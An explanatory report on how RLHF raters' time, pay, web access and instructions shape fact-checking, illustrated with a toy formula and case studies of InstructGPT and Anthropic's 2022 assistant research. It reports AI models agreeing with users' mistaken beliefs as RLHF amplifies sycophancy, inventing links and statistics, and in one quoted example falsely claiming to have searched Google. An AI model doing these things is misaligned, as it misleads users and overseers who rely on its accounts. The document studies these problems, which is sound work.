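# How Time Limits, Pay, Web Access and Instructions Decide Whether AI Raters Check Facts

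## How a rater's belief becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people prefer. Developers apply it after a language model has learned to predict text, and it helped turn text predictors into chat assistants. The feedback comes from raters, also called labelers, annotators or crowdworkers, whom a company pays directly or through a contractor to judge AI outputs. Raters usually make comparisons, each a judgment of which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better.

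Many answers contain factual claims. A rater can look a claim up or rely on what they already believe. Four working conditions affect which they do: how much time they have, how the company pays them, whether they may or must search the web, and how the written instructions treat truth.

### From a choice to a score

RLHF has three steps. First, raters compare many answers. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a single number, the score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Raters never see most of these answers. The reward model scores them instead, so a habit that runs through the raters' comparisons can shape answers that no person ever judged.

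The first step discards most of a rater's reasoning. Many interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce the mark to a pair, one "chosen" answer and one "rejected". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer is the better of the answers shown, but often not correct in any absolute sense.

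Suppose a user asks how much of the brain people use. One answer reads, "Most people use only about 10% of their brain, which leaves a great deal of untapped potential." The other reads, "People use virtually all of their brain, though not every region is equally active at once." Both are short, polite and easy to read, but only the second is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) quotes GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, giving the 10% figure in reply to this question. Newer models probably repeat such a famous myth less often, but a rater faces the same kind of choice whenever two answers differ mainly on a point of fact.

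A rater who has always heard the 10% figure will find the first answer accurate and the second one odd. If the rater chooses for that reason, without consulting anything, the choice is a belief-based judgment, meaning a judgment of a factual claim based on what the rater already thinks. Checking means consulting evidence beyond the answer and one's own memory, such as a web search, a reference book or a source that came with the task, before judging the claim.

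Belief-based judgments are often right. A rater who knows the truth about the brain picks the second answer in seconds, and the recorded choice is identical to that of a rater who spent ten minutes reading. False beliefs cause the problem. Evans and colleagues reasoned that if the people giving feedback do not reliably penalize falsehoods, the trained system will probably produce some. They added that truth is slower and harder to judge than wit or appeal. Five years later, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in comparison data, and includes fact-checking and expert raters among the remedies.

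### What people still compare

AI models now do much of the grading. In *Lecture 7* of the textbook's companion course, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Some tasks need no opinion, because a program can check a sum or test code. For the rest, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), developers rely mainly on comparisons and on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer.

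People still make some of those comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 30, 2026) describes workers on outside data platforms who help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Anthropic repeated the statement in the card for the later Claude Opus 5. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Lambert adds that leading labs guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models.

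A rater's beliefs can also affect a model through evaluation. AI graders need to be calibrated against human judgments, and companies test finished models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026 after it began selling such tests to businesses. Those voters are mostly unpaid users, so the conditions of a rater's job do not apply to them, but they too can favor an answer that repeats a myth because they believe it.

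### An illustration with three numbers

A small formula shows how much checking it takes to keep a popular myth from earning the higher score. It is an illustration and no one has fitted it to data. It needs three quantities:

- *m*, the share of raters who believe the myth;
- *c*, the share of raters who check the claim before choosing;
- *d*, the probability that a check finds the truth.

A rater whose check fails chooses the answer they already believe. Raters who do not believe the myth choose the true answer whether or not they check. Raters who believe the myth choose it unless they check and the check succeeds, which happens with probability *cd*. Raters therefore choose the myth in a share *m*(1 − *cd*) of comparisons.

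Take *m* = 0.6, which surveys suggest is a reasonable figure for a well-known myth. In a Brazilian survey summarized in *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy*, 59% of college graduates believed that we use only 10% of our brains. In *Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017), 3,045 members of the US public judged seven classic brain myths, including the 10% claim, and endorsed 68% of them on average. They were volunteers on a science website with at least some college education, so one would not expect them to do especially badly. Among Hungarian trainee teachers, 62.4% believed that sugary snacks make children less attentive, according to *The Prevalence of Educational Neuromyths among Hungarian Pre-Service Teachers*.

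Suppose also that *d* = 0.8, so that four checks in five succeed. The myth then wins 0.6 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.55 of the comparisons if one rater in ten checks, and 0.17 if nine in ten check.

The reward model turns those shares into scores. Most reward models do this with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *g* is the first answer's score minus the second's, the probability that raters prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)). Solving for *g* gives the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. The myth therefore scores about 0.2 higher than the other answer when its share is 0.55, and about 1.6 lower when its share is 0.17.

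The sign of *g* matters more than its size because it determines which answer training favors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of the last training step, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is the strength of the training. This multiplies the odds of the myth by e^(*βg*). If the language model initially writes the two brain answers equally often, the trained model reproduces the raters' split at *β* = 1 and exaggerates it at higher strengths, as the last column of the table shows.

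| Share who check (*c*) | Comparisons the myth wins | Score gap in the myth's favor (*g*) | Myth's share of answers after training at *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | +0.41 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 55% | +0.21 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 36% | −0.58 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 17% | −1.60 | 0.03% |

*All rows assume m = 0.6 and d = 0.8.*

The gap changes sign when the myth wins exactly half the comparisons, which happens at *cd* = 1 − 1/(2*m*). With *m* = 0.6, that is *cd* = 1/6, so if *d* = 0.8, about 21% of raters must check to reach it. If 90% of raters believe the myth, it wins most comparisons until *cd* passes 0.44. A myth that only a minority believes loses most comparisons even if nobody checks, though by less than it would with checking.

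Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction about the sign on factual questions in which the user voices a mistaken belief. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and rarer on the others.

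The experiment gives better evidence that scores affect a model's behavior than that raters' beliefs affect scores. The mistaken belief was the user's, and raters may favor an agreeable answer because they share the mistake or out of politeness despite knowing better. Shapira and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data does not distinguish between them.

In their analysis, two things also limit the damage. If the language model almost never writes the myth at the start, training has little to amplify. For example, if the myth started in 1% of answers, the second row of the table would end near 3%. Lopsided comparisons also count heavily, because the learned gap depends on the average log-odds over many pairs of answers to a prompt. One pair that 99% of raters decide in favor of the truth cancels about 22 pairs in which 55% favor the myth.

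The formula itself rests on several assumptions:

- The two answers are equal in everything except the fact. In practice one is usually longer or friendlier, and that moves the score too.
- Checks never mislead. A real search can land on a page that repeats the myth and change the mind of someone who was right.
- Believers check as often as everyone else. Only the believers' checking affects the result, and a person who is sure of the 10% figure has little reason to look it up. The *c* that counts may be lower than the one a project manager measures.
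- Every rater has a belief, one way or the other, and chooses by it.

### Why carelessness averages out and shared belief does not

Raters also make mistakes unrelated to belief. They get tired, misread, or click at random to finish sooner. For labeled data, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item and does not push the labels in any one direction, from systematic error, which departs from the truth in a consistent direction.

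A rater who clicks at random favors the myth half the time. A thousand such raters will split close to 500–500, give or take about 16, which produces a score gap near zero. Mixed in with careful raters, they weaken the signal but don't reverse it. Suppose nine in ten careful raters check the facts, and a fifth of the whole workforce clicks at random. The random clicks raise the myth's share of votes from 17% to 23% and shrink its score deficit against the true answer from 1.60 to 1.18. The developer can make up for the lost precision by buying more comparisons.

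Collecting more comparisons does not correct a false belief that raters share. In the case where one rater in ten checks, the myth wins 55% of the time whether there are a thousand raters or a million, and the larger sample only makes the wrong result more certain. Taking a majority vote on each pair strengthens whichever side already leads. When one in ten checks, a vote of three raters raises the myth's share from 55% to 58%, and a vote of 101 raises it to about 85%. When nine in ten check, a vote of three cuts the myth's share from 17% to under 8%.

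Most pipelines do not take a vote on each pair. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes the standard practice as collecting one judgment per pair and averaging across many different pairs inside the reward model, so nobody sees the 55–45 split on any one claim. Companies that collect several judgments per pair often look at the agreement rate, which is how often two raters make the same choice, but it can't be used to detect an error that raters share. If 95% of raters believe a myth and a tenth of them check, two raters will agree 78% of the time, nearly always on the false answer.

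Ghafouri and colleagues write that when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that records those views faithfully, disagreement is mostly random error and averaging recovers the signal. But raters who believe a popular myth can meet all three conditions, and averaging their answers then recovers a real preference for a false statement. Their own data on how harmful raters consider various prompts also contains systematic error. Raters who scored similar prompts inconsistently also scored them as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100, and dropping those raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

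All this qualifies the rule of thumb, which Lambert reports from early debates over AI feedback, that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. That may well hold on matters of taste, but when most people get a claim wrong, human comparisons are as consistently biased as a model's. A panel of models doesn't reliably avoid this problem, because models share mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

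### What the four conditions can change

The value of *m* depends on the subject and on whom the company hires. Working conditions mainly affect *c* and *d*. They hardly change *m*, except when a task supplies a reference answer that corrects the rater's belief before the rater chooses.

The time budget is the time a company allows or expects for one task. A rater with two minutes may never start a check, or may have to stop before reaching a good source.

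Pay affects *c* most directly. A piece rate is a fixed payment per finished task, so every minute of checking costs the rater money. Hourly pay removes that cost. An accuracy bonus, extra pay for judgments that match a known correct answer, gives raters a reason to check and perhaps to check thoroughly, which would raise *d*. Pay also affects how many raters click carelessly, a factor the formula leaves out.

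Web access mostly affects *d*, since a rater without it has few places to look. Requiring raters to search, rather than only allowing it, also raises *c*.

The labeling guidelines, the written instructions on what to reward and how to weigh it, can raise *c* by asking for checks or lower it by telling raters to skip them. They also affect whether raters reject an answer they know is false, which the formula assumes they do. A rater may check, learn that the 10% figure is false, and still choose that answer because the guidelines put helpfulness ahead of truth.

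Because *c* and *d* multiply, raising one does little while the other stays near zero. If nine in ten raters check but work so fast that only one check in ten succeeds, the myth wins 55% of comparisons. It wins the same share when only one rater in ten checks, but does so with care.

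## OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions, 2022: truthfulness came second in training and first in evaluation

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI made by applying RLHF to GPT-3. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling firm Scale AI. The contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked model-written answers to about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

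### How OpenAI defined a good answer

An appendix to the paper contains an excerpt from the guidelines for the final evaluations, in which raters compared the finished models. OpenAI wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each word:

- A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. It is clear, does not ramble, and addresses the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it badly.
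- A truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead the user.
- A harmless answer causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. Bad real-world advice counts as harm, so a false medical claim can fail on two criteria.

The instructions explain truthfulness with three examples. A summary should not add details that are not in the original text. An answer should not contain "clearly false information about the world", such as the claim that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. If a user asks why Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear".

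The Clinton example is easy for a rater who knows that she never went to jail, but one who doesn't could mistake the vague reply for a cautious one. The word "clearly" has the same weakness, since a popular myth doesn't seem clearly false to people who believe it.

For most tasks, raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. OpenAI allowed an exception when three conditions held together:

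1. One answer is much more helpful than the other.
2. That answer is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task is not in a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a student asks for a revision plan. One answer sets out a detailed week of work but mentions in passing that people use only 10% of their brains. The other offers two vague but true sentences. Under the exception, the rater should choose the first answer, whether or not they know the brain claim is false. If the student had asked about the brain and both answers were equally clear, the rater should choose the true one, provided they recognize it.

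When answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, OpenAI told raters to ask which was more likely to harm the user, and to mark a tie if they could not tell. For borderline cases, it told them to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, a question a person can answer from preference alone.

### The order in training

Ouyang and colleagues state that they had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the model's training data. In the final evaluations, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

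OpenAI's reason for putting truthfulness second in training had more to do with harmful requests than with false facts. Teaching a model to refuse users who ask for something potentially harmful would have required difficult design decisions, which the researchers left for later work. They worried that a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too, and that different applications carry different risks.

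Truthfulness still counted during training. Raters were to consider what a user implicitly wants, which, according to the paper, includes a truthful answer. A false answer to a factual question usually fails the user, so for many prompts raters would make the same choice whether they put truthfulness or helpfulness first. The choices differ when the less truthful answer is also the more helpful one and the exception does not apply. Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take, and one reply gives a clear, complete schedule with a wrong dose, while the other is accurate but hard to follow. A rater who puts truthfulness first must reject the schedule, but one who puts helpfulness first could choose it even after discovering the error, unless they decide that a wrong dose is no help at all.

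This probably mattered for a modest share of prompts. In the reward model's data, 12.4% of prompts were open questions, which a model has to answer from its own knowledge. Another 45.6% asked for text such as a story or an advertisement, where accuracy often matters less.

### Whether raters had to look claims up

The printed excerpt of the guidelines includes no instruction to search the web or consult a source, and no time allowance for doing so. Ouyang and colleagues explain in a checklist attached to the conference version that the full instructions were very long. OpenAI's public code repository, *InstructGPT* (2022), links to a longer document but labels it as the instructions for the final evaluations. The training instructions changed over the course of the project, so a request to search in the evaluation document would not show that raters searched while producing the training data,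 and the published record does not settle whether they did.

According to a footnote in the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI generally instructed raters to skip evaluations for which they lacked the required expertise. Some raters used a translation service for simple prompts in languages they did not speak, the only outside aid the footnote mentions.

According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), researchers also gave raters direct feedback on specific examples and talked with them informally. Raters could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, where someone may well have told them to look things up. The hiring test covered how well candidates flagged sensitive text, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, how they answered sensitive prompts, and which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognize. It did not measure how well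 they looked things up.

Checking facts would have added a lot of work. A rater ranking nine answers might face dozens of factual claims, many of them repeated across answers. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was rarely a second rater to catch mistakes.

### What the truthfulness results can show

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness in two ways. The first was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. In the introduction to their March 2022 version, they wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the results section, they called the improvement, as measured by human graders, "small but significant". The conference version says "more often" instead of "about twice as often".

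An automatic grader accounts for at least part of the discrepancy. It rated 25% of answers from the largest GPT-3 model as both true and informative, compared with 69% for the InstructGPT model of the same size. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. When people did the grading, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

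The second measure was how often the models invented details on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing a text, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. InstructGPT did so in 21% of these answers and GPT-3 in 41%.

These results show that a model trained mostly on rankings that put helpfulness first can still end up more truthful than the model it started from. They can't show how the order of the criteria affected truthfulness. GPT-3 had no rater feedback, so comparing it with InstructGPT combines the effects of the sample answers, the rankings, the choice of raters and everything OpenAI told them. Isolating the effect of the order would require a second InstructGPT, trained on rankings that put truth first. Ouyang and colleagues did not train one, and they write that the exact effect of different instruction sets needs more study.

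The closed-domain result is also weak evidence about whether raters look things up. To find an invented detail in a summary, a rater only has to read the original, which is already on the screen, whereas checking a myth about the brain requires an outside source. About a fifth of the prompts in the reward model's training data were closed-domain. Checking was easy and likely to succeed on those prompts, which means a high *d* and perhaps a high *c* in the formula above.

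OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and the trained model sometimes hedged where no doubt existed. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that no one could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because raters liked hedged answers. If so, the model easily learned the style of honest answers that the instructions asked for, because raters can reward that style without knowing whether an answer is right.

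The model also failed on questions with false premises, like the one in the Clinton example. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, crediting one to "some experts". Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the small number of such prompts in training, which would have given raters few chances to apply the guideline.

### Two later sets of instructions

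In June 2023 Nathan Lambert, then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, wrote a short guide for raters that was, by his account, partly derived from OpenAI's InstructGPT guidelines. In Lambert (2023), *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, raters mark on a scale from 1 to 8 which of two answers is more helpful, meaning whichever they personally find more useful. Accuracy is not among the criteria. The listed faults are answers that merely promise to do the task, answers that turn into an invented conversation, and incomplete text.

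Lambert says a rater who does not know the topic should do "some light research" or may skip the task. Google later took the option to skip away from its contract raters. His example is a prompt about Harry Potter and Hermione for someone who has never heard of them. Raters who believe a myth don't feel unfamiliar with the topic, so this instruction would not prompt them to check.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 of 100 raters believe the myth, 20 know it is false and 30 have no idea. If the 30 skip the task, the myth gets 50 of the remaining 70 choices, or 71%. If the 30 research the question instead, and four in five find the truth while the rest guess, the myth's share falls to 53%. It still leads because the 50 believers did no research. If everyone had to check, with the same success rate, and believers whose checks failed still chose the myth, its share would drop to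 13%.

Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI models, offers its clients an undated sample document called *Example RLHF guidelines*. Under these guidelines, raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". OpenAI's training raters also put helpfulness before truth. Mercor's definition of accuracy includes leaving out nothing relevant.

Two features of Mercor's workflow could make belief-based judgments less harmful. Raters write prompts in their own field of expertise, so fewer of them should hold the common misconceptions about it. They must also explain each ranking in writing, including any trade-offs between the criteria, so a reviewer can see when a rater chose a less accurate answer on purpose. But a rater who believes a false claim will write a sincere explanation, and the ranking steps do not include looking anything up.

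| Instructions | Order of criteria | If the rater doesn't know the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, training data | Helpfulness first | Generally skip |
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluations | Truthfulness and harmlessness first, with an exception | Generally skip |
| Lambert, June 2023 | Helpfulness only, as the rater sees it | Light research, or skip |
| Mercor, undated sample | Helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness | Raters write prompts in their own field |

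In 2021, OpenAI had already put unsupported claims at the top of its list of criteria for WebGPT, a model that answered questions using web pages.

### Asking people to think about accuracy

Moving truthfulness to the top of a list of instructions is easy, but it may not be enough to make raters check facts. Psychologists have tested a related idea in studies of the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more believable after seeing it before. This matters for raters because a false claim can appear in several of the answers they read for one prompt.

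In four experiments, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020, *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*) had participants read a list of statements and rate either how interesting or how true each one was. Participants later rated the truth of a longer list, which mixed the old statements with new ones. The false statements included "The fastest land animal is the leopard". If repetition makes a claim more believable, the old falsehoods should get higher truth ratings than the new ones.

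The first experiment tested 103 online workers on facts that many people know. Workers who had first rated how interesting the claims were gave repeated false claims an average of 2.85 on a six-point truth scale, and new ones 2.69. Workers who had first rated whether the claims were true gave repeated false claims 2.69 and new ones 2.74, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the second experiment, 99 students also judged false claims about facts that hardly anyone knows, such as who the twenty-first US president was.

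| First task | Facts many people know: falsehoods judged true (repeated / new) | Facts few people know: falsehoods judged true (repeated / new) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | 56% / 46% | 67% / 55% |
| Rate truth | 43% / 46% | 56% / 51% |

Judging truth first removed the effect of repetition for the familiar facts but only reduced it for the obscure ones. This difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment. It was significant in the third, in which Brashier and colleagues quizzed each of 68 students at the end to find out which facts they knew. It appeared again in the fourth, with two days between the first ratings and the last.

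The benefit came from memory, through a process Brashier and colleagues call internal fact checking. They dropped one participant from the first experiment for looking up answers. In this report's terms, everyone they kept was making belief-based judgments, some with more care than others. The instruction helped people use what they knew, but it did not help those who lacked the relevant knowledge. As the table shows, even students who had rated truth from the start accepted more than 40% of the falsehoods about well-known facts.

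*An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (2020) extends the finding to news headlines. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024), repetition also swayed professional moderators, and prompts to consider accuracy protected them. The moderators are the closest match to AI raters, although judging headlines is simpler than comparing long answers. The researchers also surveyed 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Among those who first rated how interesting the headlines were, repetition raised the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 4.4% in India and 7.0% in the Philippines.

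Researchers disagree about how much prior knowledge matters. Some earlier studies used ambiguous statements that participants could not judge from knowledge, and the illusory-truth effect still disappeared when people rated truth first. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) proposes that people mentally tag a statement "true" or "false" when they judge it and recall the tag later. This would explain the result, since a tag can come from a hunch. On either account, a person who already believes a myth will tag it as true, and asking for accuracy does not change the tag.

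### Assertive answers hide errors

Raters who have to report factual errors still miss many of them, especially in confident prose. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them by language models, and a separate group to score the same texts for overall quality by whatever standards they thought important. They estimated that refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered it much less. People gave truth a small weight when they chose their own criteria, as Lambert's definition of "helpful" lets them do.

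The error markers were asked directly whether each response was factually incorrect. They agreed with one another less on this than on any other kind of error, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Hosking and colleagues also showed them some answers that belonged to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Raters still marked them as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of an answer, which affects everything they mark afterwards.

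In a second experiment, the three researchers instructed the models to write some answers assertively and others cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and hid those instructions from the raters. They also carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more when the answer was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They even reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers with no instruction about tone, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones.

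The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing, and they describe the labels as not strictly unbiased. But the pattern matches an independent measure in the same data, a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone does not prove that raters reward confidence. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters scored equally highly. They call this evidence preliminary.

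OpenAI's request to reward humility works against the same bias, but it risks producing answers like the one about the pumpkin. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several worked examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of raters, but they expect these to solve only part of the problem.

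## Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022: asked to reward honesty, not expected to check facts

OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters a prioritized list of criteria. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly let its raters decide for themselves what a good answer was. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out whether the training method worked, and they left raters to interpret "helpful". They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as cost-effective as a smaller dataset checked more carefully.

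### How the chats worked

A rater opened a chat with a language model and asked for help with any text-based task, such as answering a question, writing a draft or making a decision. At each of the model's turns, the interface showed two answers. The rater picked the more helpful and honest one, marked how strong the preference was, and continued the conversation. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, and Anthropic collected about 118,000 for helpfulness. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful answer.

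Anthropic told raters to click near the middle of the scale when two answers were equally unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. It then dropped every comparison in which the rater marked the weakest possible preference. Training could therefore exclude comparisons from raters who noticed falsehoods in both answers, while including strong preferences from raters who missed them.

### What Anthropic told raters about facts

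Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to try to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but "did not expect crowdworkers to fact-check our models significantly".

Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check facts, although its written instructions asked them to. A page of expanded instructions included the sentence "Please fact check the AI" for answers that made plausible claims about something specific. Anthropic also warned raters to treat links with great suspicion, because the model had no internet access and very often invented websites. In one worked example, a reply about introducing a new dog to a cat claimed that 70% of owners with several pets have trouble between the animals. Anthropic commented that the statistic was made up and the advice wrong.

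Raters saw the basic instructions in a pop-up when they first loaded the interface, but the request to check facts was on a separate, linked page. Those who never followed the link may have seen only the general appeal to honesty. Midway through the project, Anthropic also sent its regular raters ideas for more advanced chats. It suggested asking for important information and treating factual errors as harmful, or asking nonsense questions, such as why machine screws matter when cooking pasta, to see whether the model would object.

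### Dead links

Despite the warning about links, raters often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. Bai and colleagues write that these are probably among the simplest "lies" to debunk.

To check most claims, a rater has to think of a search, find a source and decide whether to trust it. Checking a link takes one click and a few seconds, the result is usually clear, and the rater has no old belief to defend about whether a particular page exists. In the formula from the first section, *d*, the chance that a check finds the truth, is therefore close to 1. If nearly everyone assumes that a link works, *m* is close to 1 too, and an answer with a dead link beats an otherwise equal answer in a share of about 1 − *c* of comparisons. Frequent wins for dead links would then mean that few raters clicked. People who skip a check that takes a few seconds probably skip most checks that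 take ten minutes, although some may save their effort for claims that matter more, such as a medicine dose.

The observation is limited as evidence. Bai and colleagues give no figure for "often". Some raters may have clicked a dead link and chosen the answer anyway because the rest of it was better. In other pairs, both answers may have contained dead links.

### Two labor pools

Anthropic recruited raters on Upwork and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On Mechanical Turk it invited US-based workers with the site's "Masters" qualification, then looked closely at the roughly 20 who had produced the most data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. It vetted Upwork raters in a similarly light way.

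| | Mechanical Turk | Upwork |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | By the task | By the hour |
| Regular raters | About 15 | About 15 |
| Share of their weekly comparisons | 80–85% | 15–20% |

The average Mechanical Turk rater therefore produced four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork rater. Bai and colleagues say this was because the Mechanical Turk raters signed up for more work and because their pay "incentivized quicker conversations". The paper does not report hours worked, so readers can't calculate how long raters spent on each comparison.

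Anthropic tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and it raised the rate for tasks that took longer. For example, when raters complained about a slower system that generated many candidate answers and showed the best ones, Anthropic increased their pay. The increase compensated raters for waiting on the system, but not for any extra time they chose to spend looking something up. In an invented example, a rater who earns $5 for a 15-minute conversation makes $20 an hour, and five minutes of checking cuts that to $15.

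Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage "very high-quality interactions" on platforms such as Upwork, where hourly pay is easy to arrange. They judged quality mainly by how sophisticated and varied the conversations were, which is weak evidence of accuracy. They don't report whether hourly raters clicked more links or caught more false claims.

The two groups also differed in ways other than pay. People choose which platform to work on. Anthropic picked its regular Mechanical Turk raters from among the most prolific, which favors fast workers however they are paid. During the last phase of the project, only Upwork raters could edit an answer as well as choose one. The pool of raters also changed over time, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. Any of these differences could explain better conversations on Upwork. Isolating the effect of pay would require randomly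 assigning similar raters to hourly or per-task pay.

### Why Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement

Companies often check raters by mixing in items whose answers researchers have already settled, known as gold labels, and correcting or dropping raters who miss too many. Anthropic did not select raters this way. When its researchers later labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with similar projects, including InstructGPT.

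Bai and colleagues had tried asking raters to review one another's conversations, but the scores were misleading. Answers were harder to choose between in more sophisticated conversations, so raters who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Frequent updates to the models also kept changing what raters had to compare. Bai and colleagues tried scoring people on their work as reviewers too, but those scores matched poorly with their own spot checks of the conversations. They chose to judge raters by their writing instead, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of answers.

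This may well have kept some of the best raters, but it left nobody checking the facts. Because raters made up their own questions, Anthropic had no gold labels ready and would have had to research the answers itself before paying a bonus for accuracy. The 63% also does not measure how often raters got facts wrong, since it combines disagreements about truth with those about tone, length and usefulness.

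### What the preference model learned

Anthropic trained a reward model, which it calls a preference model, on these comparisons. On the same 320 or so examples, the largest version agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Training may have averaged out individual raters' carelessness, although Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was poor.

They also tested the model on comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It preferred the better answer 86% of the time, while Google researchers had reported an average human score of 75%. In three cases, however, it strongly preferred a thorough, well-written answer that was subtly false or misleading over one that admitted ignorance.

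In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the honest answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have searched Google and found an explanation on a government website, then says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 votes. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes to win. Its claim to have looked this up is also a pretense, which the expanded instructions had specifically told raters not to reward.

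Raters who don't check facts could teach a model this preference, because unless they know the number of electors, they see only that one reply answers the question and the other doesn't. But there are two other possible explanations. Anthropic's researchers wrote the false answers by hand, and the preference model had trained only on text written by AI models, so it may have misjudged the unfamiliar writing. The honest answers were also of little use, so a rater asked to weigh both helpfulness and honesty might hesitate to choose them even after spotting the error.

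Honesty improved overall. Large models did better on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA after RLHF, and the gain grew with model size. Bai and colleagues also measured how much a model without RLHF improves when the prompt includes 50 worked examples. RLHF without examples produced a bit less than half of that improvement. Bai and colleagues suppose the instruction about lying contributed, but they trained no model without it for comparison.

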